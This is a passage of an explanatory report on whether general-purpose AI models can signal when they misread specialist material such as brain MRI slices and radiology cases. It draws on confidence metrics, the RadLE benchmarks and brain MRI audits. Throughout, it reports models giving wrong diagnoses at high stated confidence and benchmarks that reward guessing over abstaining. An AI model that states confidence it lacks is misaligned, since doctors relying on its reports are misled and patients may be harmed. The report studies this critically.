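# Do general-purpose AI models know when they cannot read specialist instruments and data?

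## What it means for a model to know the limits of its reading

General-purpose AI models, or generalist models, are trained on broad data for many tasks rather than built for any one instrument. They include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Because generalist models accept pictures and data files as well as text, people show them material that used to go only to trained readers, including brain scans, X-rays, microscope images, plots from physics laboratories and the spectra chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. A specialist is a person or tool better equipped for a given reading, such as a radiologist or software built for one type of spectrum. Generalist models get many specialist readings wrong. These errors do less harm if someone can spot them before acting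 on them, and the most convenient way to do that is to use the confidence the model states in its answer.

Suppose a model receives one slice of a brain scan and answers "tumour, 95% sure". For the 95% to be useful to a doctor, about 95 in 100 such answers should be right. The model's confidence should also be lower on slices where it is likely to be wrong, so that the doctor can check those and leave the others. When confidence is low, either the model should abstain (decline to answer) or somebody should defer the case (pass it to a specialist).

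A model can fail on all three counts and still state high confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight VLMs, which anyone can download and run, on brain MRI slices. One of them, the small medical model MedGemma-4B, stated an average confidence of 0.95 while missing more than half of the lesions. Its average was the same for slices from healthy volunteers. The test did not include the large commercial models, so it does not show how they would do on the same slices.

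"Knowing one's limits" can also mean two different things. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence that does not reflect whether an answer is correct from a model's misjudgement of its own competence. A model might accurately describe itself as poor at brain MRI without indicating which of its brain MRI answers are wrong. For a doctor with many slices to read, knowing which answers to doubt is more useful than knowing that the model is generally poor at the task.

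### What reaches the model

The model usually works from less information than the specialist does. A scanner typically stores each point of an image with 12 to 16 bits, and 12 bits allow 4,096 shades of grey. The picture formats that people upload to a chatbot mostly carry 8 bits, or 256 shades, so converting a scan means choosing which differences in brightness to keep. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues clipped the extreme intensities, rescaled the rest to 8 bits, and showed each slice alone. A radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices, where a blood vessel looks like a tube and a tumour like a lump, while on a single slice both can look like a bright spot.

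Acquisition settings are also lost. An MRI scanner can image the same head in several ways, called sequences, and fluid that is bright in one may be dark in another. The people who outlined the lesions in the glioma scans had several sequences to compare, but the model received only one, and a region they outlined may not be visible on it. Scale is lost as well, because an ordinary picture file does not record how many millimetres a pixel covers, so a spot twenty pixels wide could be trivial or alarming.

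Models often receive spectra and measurements as text. A peak list gives the positions, and perhaps the heights, of the bumps in a spectrum that software or a person has counted as peaks. It leaves out the line shapes, the noise level and anything below the cut-off for counting as a peak. A table of raw numbers keeps more, but it turns a curve that a person would take in at a glance into a long string of digits.

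The model then makes its own conversion. It cuts pictures into patches and text into tokens, which are chunks of a few letters, and represents both as lists of numbers. This can cause errors on tasks that look trivial. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model of the time, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Reading a fine graduation on a scale from coarse patches may be a similar problem.

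A wrong reading can have two separate causes. A lesion may not show on the MRI slice at all, in which case no skill will find it and it is sensible for the model to ask for the other sequences or defer. The model may also overlook a visible lesion that a better reader would have found. Its confidence should fall in both cases, though it need not indicate which cause applies.

### Where a confidence value comes from

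Stated confidence is the number or grade a model gives in its answer to show how sure it is. It is easy to obtain, and it is what chatbot users see. The model generates it as text, by the same process as the rest of the answer.

Before a model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could emit. Researchers can use the probability of "yes" as a measure of the model's confidence, or average the probabilities of the tokens in a longer answer. This measure is less clear for longer answers, because the probability can be split among words such as "tumour", "mass" and "lesion" even if the model entirely favours one conclusion. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and measuring the probability of the reply "true". Many commercial services do not expose these probabilities.

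Measuring agreement across repeated answers needs no such access. An evaluator asks the question several times, or in several wordings, and counts how often the answers match. This takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a perfect agreement score.

The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is right. It needs access to the model's weights, as well as labelled examples to learn from. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) trained probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, then applied them to medical images.

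Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on five open-weight vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, using three sets of medical image questions. They evaluated each score by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. Across the three sets, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.66 for average token probability, from 0.56 to 0.63 for a self-rating from 0 to 100, and from 0.59 to 0.70 for the best probe. No source of confidence was best on all three sets, and none of these figures is good.

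Text questions give a similar ordering with a wider gap, and suggest a reason for it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Kumaran then showed each model its answer and asked whether to commit to it or reply "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence did so with 0.51 to 0.68. Yet stated confidence predicted the later decision to commit considerably better than it predicted correctness. On this evidence, "95% sure" is closer to "I will stand by this" than to an estimate of being right. The pattern recurred in four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Kumaran did not test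 images, so the explanation applies to scans only by analogy.

### Ten readings and five measures

A small invented example shows what the usual measures capture. A model reads ten slices. It states a confidence of 0.95 on five of them and gets three right, then states 0.80 on the other five and gets four right. Here cᵢ is the confidence stated on reading i, and zᵢ is 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong.

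Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the lack of it. One sorts the n answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights the gaps by the size nₖ of the group:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

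The five readings at 0.95 confidence have an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap is 0.35. The five at 0.80 have no gap, so the ECE is ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0 = 0.175.

The Brier score does without groups and averages the squared distance between each confidence and what happened:

Brier = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

The Brier score here is 2.6125 / 10, or about 0.26, and nearly 70% of that total comes from the two wrong answers at 0.95. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected score p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² is lowest, and therefore best, at c = p, so the score rewards honest confidence. A model that stated 0.70 on all ten readings would score better, at 0.21, and its ECE would be zero, although its confidence would not distinguish one reading from another.

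Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is about precisely that distinction. With c⁺ for the confidence of a random right answer and c⁻ for that of a random wrong one,

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Pairing each of the seven right readings with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right reading has the higher confidence in 3 pairs and the lower in 8, and the other 10 are ties, which count half. The score is therefore (3 + 5) / 21, or about 0.38, which means that lower confidence was the better sign of a right reading.

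A user with a workload needs something more direct. An acceptance threshold t is the confidence at or above which an answer goes into use without review. Coverage is the share of cases whose answers pass, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage(t) = (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ t) / n

selective risk(t) = (number of wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ t) / (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ t)

The error budget is the highest selective risk that the user will tolerate, say 20%. A threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 accepts five readings, two of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.80 or below accepts every reading, with a selective risk of 30%. A threshold above 0.95 accepts none. No threshold meets the budget, even though one group of answers has an error rate of exactly 20%, because that group has the lower confidence and any threshold that accepts it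 also accepts the group with the higher error rate.

Raising the threshold made things worse here, which many users would not expect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the condition for avoiding this: answers with lower confidence must be wrong at least as often as answers with higher confidence. A stricter threshold then cannot increase the expected error among accepted answers. This condition is weaker than calibration because it concerns only the order of the confidence values, so even a wildly overconfident model can satisfy it.

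Stated confidences also cluster. Most of the models in the brain MRI test gave hundreds of slices the same confidence, such as 0.90, so a threshold can only accept or reject all of those slices together.

Ten readings are far too few to trust. If four out of five are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 28% to 99%. A threshold that works on the cases used to pick it may not work on new ones, and checking this requires more labelled data.

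### Why rescaling often changes nothing

The natural response to an overconfident model is to lower its confidence values. Recalibration uses labelled examples to adjust these values after the model has produced them, without changing its answers. The most common methods are strictly increasing, so they do not change which of two answers has the higher confidence. One example is temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all the values by one fitted factor.

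No method of that kind can help with the ten readings. If g is strictly increasing, then c ≥ t exactly when g(c) ≥ g(t), so thresholds on g(c) can accept exactly the same sets of answers as thresholds on c. The best coverage available within an error budget therefore stays the same, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out. AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

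| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Best coverage at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.80, as stated | 0.175 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.72 and 0.71, order kept | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.80, order reversed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 50% |

In the middle row, the model is still useless as a filter, even though its ECE looks excellent. The ECE is low because both values now fall into the same one of the ten bins, where the average confidence of 0.715 is close to the accuracy of 0.70.

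The bottom row maps 0.95 to 0.60, the accuracy of the labelled examples at that score, and leaves 0.80 alone. A threshold of 0.80 now accepts half the readings at 20% error, although the model and its answers are unchanged. But this map reverses the original order of the scores, which requires evidence that the order was wrong, and on real data a handful of labelled cases will not supply it. Isotonic regression is a compromise that fits the best curve that never goes down. It would assign 0.70 to all ten of these readings.

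Measurements also show that a better-calibrated confidence score can be less useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared scores on a set of radiology questions under a statistically guaranteed 20% error limit. Filtering by the score with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.03, kept 7.6% of answers. Filtering by plain token probabilities, for which ECE was not a meaningful measure, kept 11.5%.

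### When an answer is worth the risk

How high the threshold should be depends on how serious mistakes are. The standard treatment goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it.

Suppose a hospital assigns a penalty of 20 to a wrong answer, 1 to a specialist referral and 0 to a right answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, accepting it carries an average penalty of 20 × (1 − p), which is less than the referral penalty when p > 0.95. In general, with error penalty E and referral penalty R, the hospital should accept the answer only when p > 1 − R/E. This calculation treats the referral penalty as fixed, and a fuller version would add the specialist's own errors to it.

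Different errors can carry different penalties. If the penalty is 20 for a missed tumour and 4 for a false alarm, a model needs more than 95% confidence to answer "no tumour" but only more than 75% to answer "tumour". ECE, AUROC and selective risk, as defined above, treat the two mistakes alike, which limits their usefulness in medicine.

The p in the rule is the actual chance of being right, and using the model's stated probability instead can greatly increase a hospital's costs. Suppose the hospital accepts the five readings stated at 0.95 and refers the other five. Two of the accepted readings are wrong, so the errors and referrals together cost 45, while referring all ten would have cost 10. Even the group whose stated 0.80 matches its accuracy is not worth accepting, because each answer has an expected cost of 4, compared with 1 for a referral.

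An error budget limits the average error rate over all accepted answers, while Chow's rule applies a threshold to each answer. If half the answers in a batch are certain and the other half each have a 60% chance of being right, the whole batch fits an error budget of 20%. But if one error is as bad as five referrals, Chow's threshold is 80%, and the less certain half would go to the specialist.

### Why a model might guess anyway

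Most tests of AI models count right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is a large part of why models guess when they don't know. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above 0. On a yes-or-no question about a tumour, a random guess earns half a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

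Scores influence which models companies build and release, so an incentive to guess affects how the models behave. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. Subtracting a point for each error gives an average score per question of −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

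Before anyone grades its answers, a model is pretrained to predict the next word of a huge body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this training produces errors even if the text contains none. They use the model to judge which statements are valid, and show that its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of misjudgement. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Misreadings of a scan probably owe more to another cause they discuss, which is that a model's internal form can be poorly suited to the task.

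Later training could correct this, but it can also make it worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) notes that developers use the maths benchmark GSM8K for training as well as testing, rewarding the right number and giving no reward for a reply without one. The paper also cites a test made up of questions on which a model should abstain. Training for reasoning lowered performance on that test by an average of 24% across two pairs of models.

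Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained unless it judged the two answers consistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject the method. But when each error lost a point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. In all four models, accuracy fell while the penalized score rose. The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer scores 1, an error loses L and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer when p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L). This is Chow's rule again. For the hospital above, a right answer gains 1 over a referral and a wrong one loses 19, so the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

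Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that they do not separate the two by experiment, so their work does not show how much the incentive explains. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes much further and argues that no change of reward could remove the cause, because a language model has no access to the world and so cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. That claim is too strong, since token probabilities in Kumaran's test separated right from wrong answers well above chance, and a model that abstains on half the questions and makes a third as many errors can evidently detect some of the cases where it would be wrong.

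Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that a model can obey a stated threshold only if it is allowed to abstain, applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The wording of the instructions affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. Telling the models the probability that their answer was correct hardly helped. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Eight further open models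 of up to 32 billion parameters were almost as unresponsive to the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

Size alone may not fix this. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 for ten models and found that the models almost never abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, they then decided for each model when to abstain by applying the right threshold to its stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, this raised Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-mini from −0.54 to −0.09 on a rescaled score. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models failed to use when deciding whether to answer. That information was not very good, however, since both models still scored below the 0 they would have earned by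 abstaining on every question.

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they too scored lower than they would have by never answering. These models date from the second half of 2025, and neither Moon nor Wang and colleagues tested their successors.

This is consistent with the incentive account, which roughly predicts that models trained only for accuracy should do badly under an unfamiliar scoring rule. But it limits what new incentives could achieve for instrument readings. A model that strictly followed a stated threshold of 0.9 would answer exactly the five of the ten readings above on which it does worst. Better scoring can teach a model to act on a signal about its own errors, and might strengthen that signal if someone supplies enough training cases where the truth is known.

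Moon's attempts at such training had mixed results. OLMo 3 7B, trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, beat constant abstention at a threshold it had not trained on, scoring +0.09 compared with −0.05 for the untrained model, but Moon ran that version only once.

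## Difficult radiology cases where "I don't know" is allowed

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests how well AI models diagnose disease from difficult medical images. The CRASH Lab, a group at Ashoka University in India that evaluates AI for healthcare, released the first version in September 2025 and a larger one in July 2026. Models had no way to express doubt in the first version, but in the second they grade their confidence in each diagnosis and can answer "I don't know." The second version also covers the large commercial models that the brain MRI test left out.

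### The first version

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists picked 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, so a wrong answer is probably due to the reader's error rather than missing information.

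In August 2025 they gave the cases to five models through ordinary chat interfaces, three times each, and to four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. Among the models, GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. At its highest reasoning effort setting, GPT-5 took six times as long as at its lowest but scored only one percentage point higher.

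These figures soon went out of date. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test for *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

The evidence that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the trainees is weaker than the title suggests. The original paper reports that the trainees' accuracy was 45% overall but 53% to 58% on each of the three types of scan, which cannot average to 45%. Weighting the three figures by number of cases gives about 56%, which would put Gemini 3 Pro roughly level with the trainees. The models' figures are consistent, so the best model's accuracy had nearly doubled in three months whichever trainee figure is right.

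None of this shows whether the models could tell their correct diagnoses from their wrong ones. The prompt asked for the single most specific diagnosis and ruled out "uncertainty statements". A wrong diagnosis scored the same as a blank, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

In one published case, a CT scan shows a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through a weak spot towards the side of the abdominal wall. The five models gave five different diagnoses, and none of them named the hernia. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote in its reasoning that it could not determine the cause of a blocked bowel from this image alone, but then answered "small bowel obstruction" without any caveat, as the prompt required. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "concluded with certainty" that part of the fatty tissue in the abdomen had lost its blood supply. It wrote with much the same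 certainty about a brain malformation that it diagnosed correctly.

Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that confident wording in a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A user might have learned more by repeating the question, because GPT-5's scores on the same cases varied between runs, with an agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### How the models misread the images

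Datta and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into three groups. In a perceptual error, the model misses a visible finding, reports one that is not there, or puts it in the wrong place. In an interpretive error, the model sees a finding but draws the wrong conclusion from it or settles on a diagnosis too early. In a communication error, the final diagnosis contradicts the findings the model has just listed. They also list four biases that can contribute to any of these errors, such as a preference for diseases common in the training data.

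GPT-5 made two perceptual errors on one image, an X-ray of the urinary tract taken with a contrast dye. It missed a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the left ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, had ballooned into the bladder. It also described multiple cysts in both kidneys, which were normal, and these nonexistent cysts made its wrong diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease look well supported.

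Some of these errors should be easier to catch than others. On one chest X-ray, GPT-5 listed signs of overinflated lungs and then called the image normal. A second pass by the same model could have found that contradiction in the text. In the ureterocele case, the text was consistent, so a user would have had to read the X-ray to see the problem, and the model had no contradiction to lower its confidence.

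Datta and colleagues did not count how often each type of error occurred, so the balance between them is unclear. They also worked from a limited sample and took their examples from GPT-5. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

### Version 2.0

Suvrankar Datta's lab ran 16 models on the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0 and compared the results with those of a panel of radiologists. For each case, a reader either gives a diagnosis with a confidence grade or answers "I don't know", which scores zero. Datta described the scoring in an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD. The grade runs from 0 for a guess to 4 for a very confident diagnosis. A right diagnosis earns that many points, and a wrong one loses that many.

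The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Datta's rule alone would give at most 800 points for 200 cases, so the lab must also rescale the scores. Multiplying them by 2.5 would give the 2,000-point maximum, with 10 points for a correct diagnosis at full confidence. These results date from July 2026 and do not cover models released since.

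The lab ranks the models in three ways, and a different model leads each ranking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads the accuracy index, which counts correct diagnoses across all 200 cases, and nearly matches the radiologists. Claude Fable 5 leads the confidence-weighted index, which is the 2,000-point score and the lab's main measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads the handover readiness index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are when it works alone, what share of cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

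Three hypothetical readers show how the rankings can differ. Each gives every diagnosis at full confidence and earns or loses 10 points for it. Coverage here is the share of cases a reader answers.

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted score | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 | 100% | 40% |
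| Skips some cases | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 600 | 70% | 29% |
| Skips most cases | 60 | 5 | 135 | 30% | 550 | 33% | 8% |

The first reader has the highest accuracy but not the highest confidence-weighted score, because its 80 errors cancel 80 of its right answers. The third reader's answers are by far the most reliable, but it leaves two thirds of the work to someone else. It may also rank first on handover readiness, depending on how much weight the index gives to coverage. Hospitals could reasonably disagree about that weight. For example, a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night may accept more errors to get more readings.

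Muse Spark's lead on handover fits with The Decoder's report that Meta had already nearly halved the model's rate of invented answers, mainly because the model now declines to answer more often. By contrast, Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but is also more confident in its wrong answers.

Handing a case to a specialist only helps if the specialist does better than the model would have. The radiologists scored less than half the maximum on these cases, and people can be overconfident too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026) reports an Israeli study in which professionals stayed very confident on hard X-rays but got only about 37% right.

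The open-weight models and the models built for medicine did much worse. They tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, frequently with medium or high confidence. MedGemma-4B showed the same pattern on brain MRI, which suggests that medical training alone does not teach a model when to decline. Medical training does not guarantee accuracy either. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mock versions of a British radiology exam on which neither the general-purpose models nor any version of MedGemma passed a single sheet. That report comes from the developer of a competing radiology model, and it measures only whether answers were right.

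Several of the top commercial models, not just small ones, gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. According to the lab, some of the models it tested would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

### What the confidence score rewards

Unlike the first version, RadLE 2.0 penalises confident guessing, but its scoring rule has a flaw that affects how well the totals measure confidence.

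Suppose a diagnosis has probability p of being right and the reader gives it grade c. The reader gains c points with probability p and loses c points otherwise, so the expected score is

cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

If p, the chance of being right, is above one half, each step up in confidence raises the expected score, so the best grade is 4. If p is below one half, the best choice is a grade of 0 or "I don't know". Grades 1, 2 and 3 are never best. For example, a reader with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.4 points from an honest middle grade of 2, but 0.8 points from a 4. Rescaling the points would not change this, as long as right and wrong answers at the same grade gain and lose equal amounts.

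This scoring can rank an overconfident reader above a careful one. Suppose two readers make the same diagnoses on 200 cases, with a 90% chance of being right on half the cases and a 60% chance on the other half. The careful reader rates confidence as 4 on the first half and 1 on the second, for an expected total of 320 + 20 = 340, or 850 on a 2,000-point scale. The bold reader rates every case 4 and expects 320 + 80 = 400, or 1,000 on the same scale. But the bold reader makes about 50 errors at full confidence, compared with about 10 for the careful reader.

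A reader who does not know the scoring rule has no reason to exploit it, but the rule still rewards bold answers whenever the reader is more likely to be right than wrong. This could make the radiologists' lead look smaller than it is. If they used the middle grades honestly on such cases, they scored lower on average than a bolder reader would have.

The remedy is to penalize errors more heavily as confidence rises. The table compares RadLE's rule with one possible alternative, in which each grade is the best choice over its own range of probabilities.

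| Grade | Gain if right | Loss if wrong, RadLE | Loss if wrong, steeper rule | When the steeper rule favours this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% to 75% chance of being right |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 75% to 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 90% to 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 | above 95% |

Moving from grade 3 to grade 4, for example, adds 1 point if the diagnosis is right and subtracts 19 more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when p is above 19/20. Under this rule, the careful reader would expect 60 points and the bold reader −1,000. Each grade would also have a definite meaning, whereas in RadLE one reader's 3 might mean "75% sure" and another's "almost certain".

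The steeper rule is closer to what a hospital needs. Under RadLE's rule, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, but the hospital in the earlier example, which counted an error as 20 times as bad as a referral, needed 95%. Tuning a model to do well on RadLE would therefore train it to answer many cases that such a hospital would rather refer.

Total scores are a poor measure of calibration. If a diagnosis at full confidence gains 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, a model could score 760, almost exactly Claude Fable 5's score, by diagnosing 76 cases correctly and answering "I don't know" to the other 124. A model that answered all 200 at full confidence would get the same score with 138 right and 62 (31%) wrong. Even a model that followed the best scoring strategy would give the same confidence rating of 4 to a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right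 and to one with a 99% chance.

A total below zero would be more informative, because it means the model would have done better by never answering. Similarly, if removing all of a model's answers at grade 3 raises its score, fewer than half of those answers were right.

The lab's charts, which count each model's right and wrong diagnoses at each confidence level, are therefore more useful than the totals. The share of diagnoses that are right at a given level shows how far a user can trust that model when it reports that level. Comparing these shares shows whether the model's 4s are any more reliable than its 2s, which matters more for deciding which cases to refer. The Decoder concludes from the charts that for several top commercial models, the confidence level is an unreliable guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

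Results from RadLE will not carry over directly to a hospital's daily work. *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), a webinar from the Radiological Society of North America, distinguishes tests of rare or difficult cases, which can expose a model's failures, from large sets of routine cases, which may better predict its clinical performance. A model whose 4s are right 60% of the time on RadLE may do far better on ordinary chest X-rays, most of which are easier to read.

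Datta told ReachMD that models trained on X-rays from northern India often miss obvious fluid around the lungs in X-rays from the south. A model's 4 could therefore be less reliable in one hospital than in another, even for the same disease.

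## Stated confidence as a filter for brain MRI readings

A hospital cannot tell from RadLE's totals which answers it could use without review. Two linked studies from a research group in Atlanta examine this question for brain MRI, using small open-weight models. In August, *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) compared six models' stated confidence with their accuracy on five simple questions. In November, for one of those questions, whether a slice shows a tumour, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues searched for a threshold for accepting answers that would keep errors within a set limit.

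### Questions with answers already on file

The August audit used 4,102 images. Of these, 1,350 were slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. These slices came from BraTS 2024, a public collection built for a competition to outline tumours by computer. Another 2,682 were slices from 100 healthy volunteers in IXI, a collection from Imperial College London. The remaining 70 were controls that showed no brain, either photographs or synthetic noise.

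Having radiologists label thousands of slices is slow and expensive, so the audit asked only questions that a program could mark from existing files.

| Question | Options | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which MRI sequence is this? | 7 | Scanner settings stored with the scan |
| In which plane does the slice lie? | 3 | How the researchers cut the slice |
| Is this a brain MRI? | 2 | The collection that supplied the image |
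| Is a tumour visible? | 2 | Whether the lesion mask covers at least 25 points of the slice |
| Which side is the lesion on? | 4 | Position of the mask relative to the midline |

A lesion mask is a file that marks which points of a scan belong to the lesion. The researchers checked the mask slice by slice, because a patient with a tumour also has many slices that show no tumour, and "no" is the right answer for those.

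Each model saw a single slice, chose among options listed in random order and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Five were generalists: InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-12B. The sixth was the medical model MedGemma-4B. All six are small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

### Most errors came with high confidence

In the audit, "coverage" means the share of questions a model answered. It was 100% for five models and 99.6% for Gemma-4-12B, so the models rarely, if ever, expressed doubt by not answering. The table counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the model stated a confidence of 0.8 or more.

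| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence when wrong | Confident errors, share of all answers | Abstention on non-brain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51% | 0.36 | 0.84 | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 36% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 46% | 74% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57% | 0.38 | 0.95 | 43% | 50% |
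| Gemma-4-12B | 67% | 0.31 | 0.97 | 33% | 75% |

Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong. Errors made up 33% of its answers, and errors with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 also made up 33%, so practically all its errors were confident ones. A doctor who checked only answers with a confidence below 0.8 would have caught almost none of Gemma's errors, but about a quarter of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the least accurate of the six models.

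The six models' Brier scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, where lower is better. All six would have scored better by stating 50% confidence in every answer, which gives a score of 0.25 regardless of accuracy.

These figures pool five questions that vary widely in difficulty. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the possible true answers, allows a fairer comparison with guessing. The models scored 0.23 to 0.35 on identifying the side of the lesion, where guessing gives 0.25. On the plane of the slice, Gemma-4-12B scored 0.74 and the others 0.33 to 0.48, where guessing gives 0.33. On tumour detection, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. A user who had seen a model do well on the easy questions would have had little reason to expect it to fail on the others.

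The controls were a simpler test of whether a model declines when there is nothing to read. Models appropriately abstained in 37% to 75% of cases. Failure to recognise the images explains only part of their failure to abstain. Asked directly whether a picture was a brain MRI, the five generalists had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.91, which is possible only if they identified at least 82% of the controls correctly. One of those five, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, still had the lowest abstention rate. With only 70 controls, the percentages are rough, but the gap between recognising a bad input and declining to interpret it is large.

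### What medical training changed

MedGemma-4B is based on Gemma-3-4B. Google kept the language model's general design and trained the image encoder further on medical images, so comparing the two gives some idea of how medical training affects a model's ability to recognize its limits.

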